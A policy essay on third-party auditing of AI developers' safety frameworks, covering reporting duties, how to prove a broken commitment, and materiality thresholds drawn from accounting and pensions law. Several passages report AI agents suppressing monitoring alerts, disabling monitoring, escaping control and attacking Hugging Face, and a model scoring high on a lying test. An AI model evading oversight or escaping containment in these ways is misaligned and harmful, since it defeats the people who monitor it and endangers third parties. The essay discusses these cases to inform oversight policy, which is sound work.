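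A reporting duty does little if auditors do not find the wrongdoing. Dyck and colleagues found that auditors exposed about 10% of the frauds in their sample, employees 17%, and industry regulators and the media 13% each. These figures exclude cases that the companies' own managers or boards revealed. When the researchers gave more weight to larger frauds, the auditors' share fell to 7% and the media's rose to 24%.

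The auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% after an October 2002 auditing standard required them to look more actively for fraud. According to GAO, the requirements included team discussions of how fraud might occur and checks on whether managers had overridden internal controls. The increase also came soon after the Enron and WorldCom scandals and the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms, so the standard may not explain all of it. Still, the increase suggests that better instructions on what to look for could matter at least as much for AI auditors as a duty to report what they find.

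This sample includes only frauds that became public. An auditor who persuaded a company to stop a fraud early would not appear in it, so 10% probably understates what auditors contribute.

### Permission instead of a duty

In 2012 the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, which writes the ethics code that many national accountancy bodies adopt, proposed requiring auditors to report some suspected illegal acts to an authority. After strong objections, it issued rules in 2016 on *non-compliance with laws and regulations* (NOCLAR) that let auditors decide whether to report.

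An auditor who suspects non-compliance must first understand what happened, then raise it with management and the directors, and judge whether they have responded adequately. If they have not, the auditor considers whether the public interest calls for further action, such as resigning or telling an authority. Relevant factors include how much harm the conduct could cause, whether an authority can act on the information and whether the law would protect the auditor. Telling an authority in good faith under these rules does not breach the code's duty of confidentiality, though local law may forbid it. An auditor who believes a breach is imminent and would cause substantial harm may go to an authority immediately.

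An AI auditor following these rules would almost certainly not report the five-week lapse, because the developer fixed the monitoring and nobody was harmed. It might report a developer that refused to install a safeguard before a release, if the auditor was willing to lose the client. The rules are better suited to cases that no drafter foresaw, because the auditor can weigh the actual danger instead of applying a threshold.

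The code also binds only accountants. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a large accounting firm could review a developer together with a specialist evaluation firm. If the two firms found a breach, the accountants might have ethical rules on reporting it, while the evaluators might have only their contract to follow. A legislature that prefers to permit reporting rather than require it would therefore have to write a permission that covers every kind of AI auditor.

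In June 2023, the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), proposed strengthening auditors' duties to identify, evaluate and communicate possible breaches of the law, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB calls off NOCLAR for this year*. Auditors would have told the company's management and audit committee about these possible breaches, so the proposal would not have created a new way to report them to the government.

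Audit firms and state accountancy societies still objected strongly to the proposal, and the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, organised a letter-writing campaign against it with the US Chamber of Commerce. The main complaints were that auditors lacked the legal expertise to do the work and that audits would become much more expensive. Bass, Burke and Polimeni (2025) report that investors generally supported the proposal, while auditors and corporate leaders criticised it.

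The PCAOB said in November 2024 that it would take no further action that year on noncompliance with laws and regulations, or NOCLAR (Ho, 2024, *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now*). In May 2026 its new leaders dropped nearly all the rule-writing projects left over from the Biden administration (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects*). In June they asked the public whether to revisit NOCLAR (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*). The Center for Audit Quality's *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on Standard Setting* (2026) recommended giving priority to projects on NOCLAR and fraud, though this does not mean the Center now supports the 2023 version.

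The complaint about expertise is weaker for AI, because a compliance auditor would check a specific set of promises rather than watch for breaches of any law. It still applies when a promise is ambiguous, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The proposal's fate also suggests that a legislature should not assume auditors will welcome a duty, even one that brings them more business.

### Other ways to learn of a breach

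Officials could ask developers to report their own breaches. Australia requires this of licensed financial firms, which filed 12,298 reports in the year to June 2024, according to ASIC, the country's financial regulator. The firms reported paying about A$92 million in compensation to some 494,000 customers, which suggests that they reported breaches that had harmed customers. A developer can also spot breaches in teams and periods that an annual audit may never sample.

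Self-reporting is slow when a company does not notice or investigate its own failures. Money Management's *Small AFSLs on the rise but breach reporting low* reports that Australian firms took a median of 73 days to identify a breach and begin investigating it, and an average of 415 days because some took years. The firms had 30 days to report, starting when they knew there were reasonable grounds to think a breach had occurred, or were reckless about whether there were. A developer could similarly delay a report by investigating slowly, and would have little reason to report a breach it was hiding.

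A statute could instead require that the authority receive the auditor's entire report at the same time as the developer, as the FRONTIER bill would for licensed assessors. The auditor would then not have to decide which findings are serious enough to pass on. Officials would learn of breaches too small to trigger a reporting duty, and could notice if the same team kept committing them. But a dangerous breach could go unreported for months while the auditor finished the report, and an auditor that lost the contract might never deliver one. The developer could also still press for softer wording during drafting.

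Public reports would help when an authority ignores a warning, as the Bank of England did with BCCI. They would also let other evaluators judge the quality of the work, which Siegel-Singh recommends. But a public report has to leave out more than a confidential one. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with a right to publish their findings. The company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. Krywko quotes Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, as expecting redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". A confidential report to officials could include the disputed passages.

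Paying whistleblowers would do most to expose deliberate concealment. American law gives people who reveal fraud against the government between 15% and 30% of the money the government recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where such rewards are more often available, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained after they accounted for other industry characteristics. Successful claimants in their sample received an average of $46.7 million.

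Rewards may also deter misconduct. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes a study in which signs of accounting fraud became less common at companies exposed to state laws that offer rewards. Auditors' fees for those companies fell by about 5%, perhaps because the auditors considered them less risky. The study used statistical warning signs, so it does not measure fraud directly.

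Protection without payment has a weaker record. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protections Congress gave employees in 2002 led more of them to expose fraud. Of the employees in their sample who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. Britain's FCA does not pay whistleblowers, and MoneyAge's *FCA receives 281 whistleblowing reports in Q4 2025* says only 3% of reports that quarter led to significant action. The low rate may reflect the quality of the reports or the FCA's response to them, so it is unclear whether payment would have helped.

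A reward set as a percentage of the penalty would probably be too small to persuade AI employees to report. At SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, 30% would be $300,000, and an employee could lose more than that by leaving before receiving company shares. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that most OpenAI staff could lose lucrative future payouts if the company dismissed them, and that its whistleblowing channels run through the same legal team that would defend the company. A legislature could instead offer a fixed reward based on the seriousness of the breach.

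The table compares each substitute with a duty on auditors to report serious breaches promptly.

| Substitute | What it could catch that a duty would miss | What a duty could catch that it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to report | Dangerous conduct that falls outside the statutory threshold | Breaches that an auditor keeps quiet about to keep the client |
| Developer self-reporting | Breaches in teams or periods the auditor did not examine | Breaches that the developer disputes, hides or has not noticed |
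| Whole report sent to the authority | Minor breaches, and patterns among them | Breaches that need attention before the report is finished, and findings from an audit that ends early |
| Public reports | Breaches that officials know about but ignore | Breaches whose details the developer may lawfully redact |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | Concealment that an auditor could not detect | Breaches that no employee recognises or is willing to report |

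Sending the whole audit report to the authority is the best starting point, because it removes the developer's control over the report and requires no extra judgement from the auditor. A duty to report promptly would then be needed only for serious breaches found during the year and for audits that end early. This would be much less work than reporting every broken commitment, and it would produce fewer of the defensive reports that burden bank and tax regulators. Neither measure would do much about a developer that deceives its auditor, which is the best reason to add rewards for employees who report breaches.

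### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Most public argument about AI audits in these two years concerned who should perform them and how independent the auditors should be. Much less of it addressed what an auditor should do about a breach. Developers have supported outside scrutiny in general terms. By 2025 Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had promised to commission compliance reviews, and chief executives of leading AI companies committed to third-party audits after the hacking incidents of 2026. These promises do not amount to support for requiring auditors to report findings to a government without the company's consent.

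Transformer reports that the Consumer Technology Association and several other industry groups opposed even SB 53, which does not require an audit. No individual AI company openly opposed the bill, and Anthropic supported it.

Lawmakers have mostly focused on creating competent auditors. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, called on governments and AI companies to set up committees to develop standards, and said evaluators would "hold them accountable". US Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a committee vote on the FRONTIER bill in September 2026.

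More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter that month asking developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. They also asked each developer to give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff. Editorial control would help evaluators determined to publish. It would do less for those Bauer-Kahan described, who could already say more than they do but worry that the developer won't give them access again.

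## Establishing that a commitment was broken

An auditor with a duty to report breaches must be able to prove them, and developers generally haven't written their frameworks to make that easy. Homewood and colleagues warn that some commitments are vague enough to cover a wide range of conduct, which can turn a compliance review into box-ticking. They give the example of OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI described its risk thresholds as "speculative". An auditor can still reach a defensible conclusion about many commitments if it establishes what the developer promised before examining what the developer did.

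### From framework to finding

The auditor first needs a dated copy of the framework that was public on the day in question, and needs to know which of the developer's documents count. Anthropic, for example, has two. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article presenting the Midas Project's findings, that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations, and expects that Anthropic would pass an audit against it. An auditor hired to check only the compliance framework could ignore a broken promise in the RSP, so the statute or the contract should list the documents the audit covers.

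Next, the auditor rewrites each commitment as a sentence that evidence could show to be true or false. The developer in the five-week case promised that monitoring would be in place before its researchers used the model heavily, which nobody can test until someone defines "heavily." The auditor should first look for a definition in the developer's internal procedures. If there is none, the auditor might write: "Monitoring covered every internal session from the first day on which more than 50 employees used the model."

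The threshold of 50 employees is arbitrary, so the auditor should show it to the developer before opening the logs. Otherwise the developer can fairly complain that the auditor chose the number to produce a breach. The auditor can also test other thresholds. If monitoring was late whether the threshold is 20 employees or 200, the choice doesn't affect the finding.

Some commitments can't be rewritten in this way. Homewood and colleagues quote an Anthropic policy under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. Anthropic could not break this commitment, because "may" doesn't require it to do anything. They suggest that developers replace such clauses with if-then commitments, which state the condition that triggers an action, and that reviewers list every commitment that needs clearer wording. The list would also be useful to an authority, because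 a clean audit means little if the auditor could test only a third of the framework.

Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to assess compliance. A reviewer can apply the framework's text as it stands, translate it into specific controls and check that each is in place, or translate it into processes and rate how mature each one is. Controls are the most useful for proving a breach because each is either in place or not. A low maturity rating may help managers improve, but it proves a breach only if the developer promised a higher one. Applying the original text takes the least work, but it leaves disputes about its meaning until both sides know which interpretation favors them.

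The auditor then decides what evidence would show compliance. Homewood and colleagues divide the possible sources into four groups, which in the five-week case would give the auditor:

- structural information, such as a policy that makes a named team responsible for monitoring;
- procedural information, such as the launch checklist for the model;
- operational information, such as an interview with the engineer who switched the monitoring on; and
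- technical information, such as the deployment logs and monitoring records.

The policy and the checklist would show that the developer meant to comply. The engineer might remember the delay, but only the technical records would reliably show when it happened. The "minimalist" review that Homewood and colleagues outline uses only structural sources, so it would almost certainly miss the lapse.

Even technical records can mislead. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An empty alert log could therefore mean either that a model behaved well or that it stopped the alerts. An auditor should compare records from separate systems that the model could not all have reached, such as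 the monitoring software's log and the data centre's own record of computing use.

Many commitments apply only to models that cross a capability threshold, so the auditor also has to examine any decision that a model is below the threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's RSP, said that its original version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But a developer that unreasonably declared a model below the threshold could avoid a costly safeguard, and an auditor who checked only the safeguards would find nothing missing.

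The auditor should ask for the results of any internal compliance review. Homewood and colleagues recommend that companies conduct one before the external review so that they can fix problems early. That saves money, but the developer may have repaired the breaches by the time the external auditor arrives, in which case the internal review may be the best record of them.

After drafting a finding, the auditor gives the developer the supporting evidence and its interpretation of the commitment, and asks for a written reply. The developer may show that the auditor used the wrong version, overlooked an exception or misread a log, or it may argue that the commitment meant something else. A memo recording that other meaning before the release is better evidence than a lawyer's letter written after the accusation. Even so, the memo proves only that the developer was sincere, because the public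 and any authority relying on the framework had only the published words.

Finally, the auditor states its conclusion. It should give separate levels of confidence for the facts and for its reading of the commitment, because the two can differ widely. In the five-week case, it might report high confidence in both, because two independent systems agree on the dates and there is a gap under every plausible meaning of "heavily". In other cases, it may have to report that the developer broke the commitment on one reading and kept it on another, or that the evidence is inconclusive. Reporting "could not determine" is better than guessing because, as Homewood and colleagues point out, reviewers may clear a company that has broken its framework or wrongly accuse one that has followed it.

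### Who can do the work

Few organisations have all the skills this method requires. Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of possible reviewer in May 2025. The table gives three of their five criteria.

| Reviewer | AI expertise | Experience of compliance reviews | Ability to handle sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC, Deloitte) | Low | High | High |
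| AI evaluation firms, such as METR | High | Low | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | Low | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements about whole categories, so an individual firm could be much better or worse. They still suggest that an accounting firm could establish when an approval was missed but might not know whether a test of deceptive behaviour was sound, while an evaluation firm would have the opposite problem.

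A joint review by both firms would fill the gaps, but Homewood and colleagues warn that sharing work can make it unclear who is accountable. A reporting duty makes that risk more serious, because each firm may assume that the other will report. An AI statute could follow DAC6 and require each firm to report unless it can prove that the other already has.

### Four kinds of breach

The simplest breach to establish is a missed procedure, where the developer skipped a promised step or took it too late. For example, it might have released a model before finishing a test, or changed its framework without the board approval that the framework required. The auditor can usually establish this from dates and signatures, and does not need to show that the step would have made any difference.

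Proving that a safeguard was absent takes more technical skill. A developer may have installed a filter that blocks few of the requests it was meant to block, or monitoring that covers only some sessions. The auditor can test for a level of performance if the developer promised one in its framework. If the developer promised only "robust" monitoring, the auditor can certify a breach when there was no monitoring at all, but has much less basis for certifying one when the monitoring was weak.

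A false statement about compliance is a separate breach, even if the model was safe. A developer that denies a lapse has broken its original commitment and also misled anyone who relied on the denial. The auditor compares what the developer told the public or an authority with the records. It should also find out what the people who approved the statement knew at the time, to tell a mistake from a deception.

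The hardest case is a commitment that the developer weakened just before it would have applied. Suppose a framework requires a pause when a model reaches a certain score. The developer learns in March that its next model will probably reach that score, removes the pause in April and releases the model in May. A law that requires the developer to follow its framework cannot be used to enforce the pause, because the framework no longer includes it by the time of the release. Such laws let developers rewrite their frameworks, which Gallagher identifies as one of the main gaps in current law.

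The developer could still have broken the law in how it made the change. It might have failed to publish the new version and a justification on time, ignored the framework's own rules for amendments, or told customers after April that the pause still applied. An auditor can check all of these. If the developer did none of these things, the auditor should report the sequence of events without calling it a breach, as the hallmark for loosened thresholds would require.

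### GPT-5.3-Codex: two readings of one promise

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether OpenAI had promised safeguards against deception and sabotage for every model rated High in cybersecurity, as the Midas Project argued, or only for those that could also work alone for long periods. An auditor would have written a separate test for each reading. On the Midas Project's reading, the evidence of a breach is strong and comes largely from OpenAI. Gallagher reports that OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that these might not appear to meet the framework's standard. An auditor with access to the safeguards could have checked whether they met it.

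On OpenAI's reading, an auditor could have examined the company's proxy tests and might have found them convincing. But it could not have certified compliance with much confidence, because the promise would depend on an ability that nobody could measure well.

The auditor would also have had to say which reading was better. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Gallagher's account is not neutral, because the Midas Project made the original accusation. But OpenAI's use of the word "ambiguous" weakens its defence, since OpenAI wrote the rules and could have removed the ambiguity before the release. An auditor could therefore reasonably have reported a probable breach, with high confidence in the facts and moderate confidence in the reading. To certify a definite breach, the auditor would have needed more evidence, such as internal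 documents showing that OpenAI's staff had read the promise as the Midas Project did.

The phrase "activating associated safeguards" raises the separate question of whether OpenAI made a false statement about compliance. The admission on page 29 makes that charge harder to prove, since a careful reader of the whole report would have learned of the problem, although someone who read only the introduction would not.

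### Anthropic's promise to define the next level

Anthropic's first RSP, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each level. The company said it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". This was meant to ensure that the company understood the next level of danger before its models reached it.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections because its evaluators had found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published the day of the release, reported that the Responsible Scaling Policy then in force, updated on 14 May, did not publicly define ASL-4.

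Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted that the policy had high-level thresholds, but noted that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching the next level. The current policy did not describe these in detail.

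An auditor applying the version in force could not have certified a breach, because that version no longer contained the promise. Under the 2023 version, a breach would have been likely but not certain. Anthropic said it was applying ASL-3 protections as a precaution and had not established that the model needed them, so it could have argued that it had not yet "reached" ASL-3. The promise also required Anthropic to "define" ASL-4 but did not explicitly require it to publish the definition. An auditor inside the company could have asked for any unpublished thresholds and tests.

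A separate question is whether Anthropic weakened the promise to escape it. The most important evidence is what the company expected when it made the change in October 2024, about seven months before the release. If its tests and forecasts already showed that the next model would probably need ASL-3 protections, the timing would look suspicious. Otherwise the change would look like an ordinary revision. An auditor could also have checked whether Anthropic followed its procedure for changing the RSP, which required the board to approve changes in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

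Anthropic disclosed the change in a marked-up copy linked from the version history page on its website, but the main version history did not mention that the promise had been removed. In February 2026, according to Gallagher, Anthropic went further and dropped the RSP's central commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. An auditor checking conduct after that date could not report a failure to pause as a breach of the new policy.

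### Google's late report and a disputed update

In July 2023 Google joined other AI companies in promising the White House to publish a report, including safety test results, on each significant new model it released to the public. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 but did not publish a model card, a short document on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, until mid-April. Obsolete criticised Google DeepMind, without naming the model, for going weeks without a safety report on its flagship and for giving little detail in the first one.

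Google said that the release was experimental and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. An auditor could easily have certified the delay of about three weeks, but a breach would have been harder to certify because the promise set no deadline. The "experimental" label is a weaker defense than the missing deadline, since the public could already use the model and the promise covered public releases. If Google had promised a report by the day of release, the auditor could have established a breach mostly by comparing dates.

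A later dispute about Google's Frontier Safety Framework depended more on facts. In the framework, Google promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

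Gallagher reports that Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google then said it had run additional evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which Gallagher takes as a sign that Deep Think had been running on a new model.

An auditor could have settled most of this from Google's records, which would show which model was serving users on 12 February and when the additional evaluations took place. If the evaluations came before the launch and covered the relevant risks, Google kept its promise, because the quoted wording required it to evaluate the update but not to publish the results. If they came afterwards, Google probably broke its promise, even if Deep Think was running on the older model, because a large improvement in performance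 was enough to require new tests. To measure that improvement, however, the auditor would have needed to compare the update with the previous version of Deep Think, whereas Gallagher compares it with the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. If Google's first answer about the underlying model was wrong, that would be a separate false statement.

A numerical limit leaves much less room for argument. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that, as Gallagher describes it, barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Unless the framework contained such an exception, an auditor could have certified a breach with high confidence. The promise was voluntary, though, and SB 53 was not yet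 in force.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. That was within the limit, but an auditor should ask how many times xAI ran the test and whether it reported every result. A developer that runs a test repeatedly and reports only the best score can satisfy a numerical promise without making the model more honest.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He had begun investigating the company after its models attacked Hugging Face in July (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI developed and tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about both. It also states that OpenAI admitted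 losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are incidents OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks (IBTimes UK, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).

The suit alleges violations of the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a *public nuisance*, meaning that it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation.

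The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but apparently not as a separate claim. The state uses the allegation to argue that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading. The statutes cited on the complaint's first page do not include SB 53, and IBTimes UK's account of the two claims does not mention it. The state could still argue, as part of its claim about unlawful practices, that OpenAI violated SB 53, but it would have to prove that violation. "Internal policies" may include rules that OpenAI never published, so the phrase does not necessarily refer to the Preparedness Framework.

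The state may have chosen the older law, even though SB 53's maximum penalty per violation is 400 times higher, because it wants court-ordered changes more than fines and could count many more violations. Deception may also be easier to prove than a breach of the framework, because the state can compare OpenAI's assurances to the public with the events in July. To prove that OpenAI broke its promise to halt development at the Critical level, the state would have to establish that the models met a disputed technical definition.

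According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. Yet KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests. The complaint also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

An auditor asked to check the assurance would still have to decide what "oversight" means. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. OpenAI could argue that an AI monitor running day and night is constant oversight. The auditor would then need to find out whether the monitor raised an alert, whether anyone read it, and how long that took.

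The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling the attack a "warning shot" and evidence of what capable agents can do "without proper safeguards". This comes close to admitting that its safeguards were inadequate, but it does not establish that they fell short of what OpenAI had promised. In response to California's suit, OpenAI told the Associated Press that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

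The state also says it is still short of evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the complaint is right, the state went to court without the internal test logs and alert records that an auditor would have examined first.

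## Setting the threshold for a reportable breach

An auditor who has established a breach must still decide whether it is important enough to report. Accountants call this importance *materiality*, and American courts and regulators have spent half a century defining it. Their definition is more useful for AI safety than the calculations they use to apply it.

### Materiality in accounting

The legal definition of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries and put five nominees on its ten-member board. The board then proposed selling TSC's assets to National, and the shareholders agreed. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the document sent to voters had left out further signs of National's influence, such as that National's president chaired TSC's board.

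A lower court had treated as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this threshold too low and warned that it might lead companies afraid of liability to bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". Under the Court's own test, an omission is material only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that reasonable shareholders *would* give the missing fact weight when they vote. The fact need not change the vote, but it must significantly alter the "total mix" of information. Because voters already knew about the 34% stake and the five nominees, the Court would not treat the chairmanship as obviously material.

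Many accountants adopted a rule of thumb that was easier to apply: an error of less than 5% is immaterial. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) allows companies and auditors to start with this rule but not to rely on it alone. A company that earned $97 million and reported $100 million has overstated its profit by only about 3%. But if analysts had expected $99 million, the error hid the company's failure to meet their forecast. The bulletin also warns about small errors that turn a loss into a profit, help managers earn a bonus or conceal an unlawful transaction.

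The staff are especially wary of small misstatements that managers make on purpose. Intent does not automatically make a misstatement material, but managers who falsify a figure presumably think investors would care about the difference. Investors would probably also want to know if managers routinely adjusted earnings by just under 5%, and a published numerical threshold invites that kind of behaviour.

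The bulletin is staff guidance, not a formal SEC rule. On its 25th anniversary, experts saw no need to change it but thought people might need better training in applying it, according to Thomson Reuters' *No need to change SEC guidance on materiality* (2024).

### Why safety has no 5% rule

An accountant can compare an error with the company's profit because both are in dollars. A safety auditor has no equivalent total. It could count commitments and find that a developer broke 2 out of 80, or 2.5%, but this would treat a late document as equal to an unprotected copy of the model weights. It could measure time instead and find that 35 days without monitoring is about 10% of a year, but the danger depends on what the model was doing on those days. The ideal measure would be how much the breach added to the total risk of serious harm, but nobody can reliably estimate the added risk or the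 total.

An auditor also should not wait for conclusive statistics. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a drug manufacturer wanted a rule that reports of harm are material only if they show a statistically significant increase in risk. According to the law firm Proskauer, the Supreme Court rejected this rule and again applied the "total mix" test. A few worrying results from an AI model could likewise be material before there are enough of them to prove a pattern.

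The definition in *TSC* still works for AI if the drafter replaces the shareholder deciding how to vote with an attorney general deciding whether to investigate, sue or ask for changes. A breach would then be material if there were a substantial likelihood that the attorney general would consider it important in making one of those decisions.

### Tests that a statute could use

Illinois will require auditors to state whether a developer has "substantially complied" and to describe any "material deviations". The engrossed act defines neither phrase, and neither does the FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Illinois is the first state to require these audits every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), so auditors have no earlier state practice to copy. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that Illinois would make private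 parties reach "highly subjective determinations" (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

"Substantially complied" would be a poor trigger for a report because it describes the developer's conduct as a whole. If a developer kept 79 of 80 commitments, an auditor could truthfully say it had substantially complied, even if the broken commitment protected the model weights. "Material deviations" is better because it applies to each breach separately, but it leaves open to whom the deviation has to matter. An auditor trained in finance may think of investors, while one from an evaluation firm may think of the people a model could hurt.

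The FRONTIER bill requires a developer to publish a justification for any "material modification" of its framework, which includes a significant change in how it assesses, mitigates or manages catastrophic risk. An auditor could apply this definition to a breach by asking whether rewriting the framework to allow what the developer did would have been a material modification. In the five-week case, the rewritten framework would let researchers use a new model heavily for five weeks without the promised monitoring. That is clearly a significant change, so the lapse would be a material deviation. This approach is simple, and it stops a developer from doing quietly what it would have had to justify in public. But it treats a single slip as if it were a policy, so it would exaggerate the seriousness of some accidents.

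A statute could instead base the duty directly on whether the breach matters to the authority, as Britain's *Pensions Act 2004* does. The Act requires trustees, employers, administrators and professional advisers to report a breach if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has happened and is "likely to be of material significance to the Regulator". British bank auditors have a lower threshold and must report a breach that *may* be of material significance to their regulator. The difference resembles the one between "might" and "would" in *TSC*. Under either wording, the reporter has to know what the regulator considers significant, so the test works badly until the regulator explains this.

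A fixed list gives the auditor more guidance. The three UK charity regulators list nine matters that auditors must always report, including dishonesty that causes a significant loss, evidence that a charity has put the people it helps at significant risk of abuse, and any modified audit opinion. Auditors must also report anything else they judge important enough. A list for AI audits would resemble the hallmarks tax advisers use, except that every item would be a breach.

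Six of the nine items on the charity list depend on whether something is "significant" or "material", so applying the list still requires judgement. The regulators explain that these words do not refer only to money. They give the example of a questionable £1,000 invoice at a charity with income and spending of over £100,000. The amount may be immaterial, but if a trustee or senior officer spent the money improperly, it could show that financial controls have broken down and that the charity has a culture of dishonesty.

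Auditors may also apply their own threshold to items that need almost no judgement. Some told the Charity Commission, for example, that the problem behind a modified opinion was too minor to report.

### The pensions traffic lights

The most detailed of these schemes comes from the British pensions regulator. The Pensions Regulator's *Decision to report* (2024) asks reporters to consider a breach's cause, its effect, the reaction to it and its wider implications. The Pensions Regulator's *Assess whether to report a breach of the law* (2024) then sorts breaches into three colours:

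- A red breach has a bad cause (such as dishonesty, negligence or ineffective controls), a significant effect, an inadequate reaction or wider implications. Any one of these is enough, and the reporter must always report it.
- A green breach has none of these problems and needs no report.
- An amber breach does not clearly fit either description. The reporter weighs all four factors and reports the breach if still in doubt.

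Read literally, these rules would make many trivial breaches red, because most mistakes involve some carelessness or a weak control. The regulator is more lenient in its examples. In one, a pension scheme's managers knowingly let members see slightly out-of-date figures for about two weeks a year, because an extra calculation would have taken significant work and cost. The regulator rates this green, even though a deliberate breach is normally red. The managers were looking for ways to shorten the delay, and the effect on members was small.

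Shropshire Council's *2025/2026 Employer Breaches by RAG Rating* shows how one public body uses the scheme. The council defines green and amber by the four factors taken together, so one bad factor need not decide the rating. The table lists 114 green breaches by employers, 37 amber and none red for April 2025 to February 2026. The lack of red breaches could reflect good conduct by employers or lenient rating by the council.

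A drafter who copies the scheme should therefore state whether one bad factor is enough to make a breach reportable. For AI, the best rule is probably that dishonesty is always enough and that auditors should weigh the other factors together. The authority should also publish worked examples, which would do more than any definition to make auditors' decisions consistent.

### Four invented breaches

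The table applies the pensions scheme, read in the light of the regulator's examples, to four invented breaches by an AI developer.

| Breach | Cause | Effect | Reaction | Wider implications | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The developer publishes a model card three weeks late | The employee who writes the cards fell ill | Outsiders lacked safety information for three weeks | The developer published the card and trained a deputy | None apparent | Green |
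| (b) The developer runs a promised test of hacking ability 12 days after internal deployment instead of before | A team began using the model early, for unclear reasons | Staff used a model of unknown ability for 12 days; it then passed the test | The developer ran the test but has not changed its launch procedure | Other teams may do the same | Amber |
| (c) A promised control on model weights is absent for two months, and the board does not know | A software update disabled the rule that two people must approve any copying | One person could have copied the weights; the logs show no copying | The developer restored the control on discovering the fault | The board may be unaware of other failures | Red |
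| (d) The developer publicly claims full compliance while the control in (c) is missing | The executive who approved the statement knew it was false | The public and officials received false assurance | The developer corrected the statement a week later | Its other statements may be unreliable | Red |

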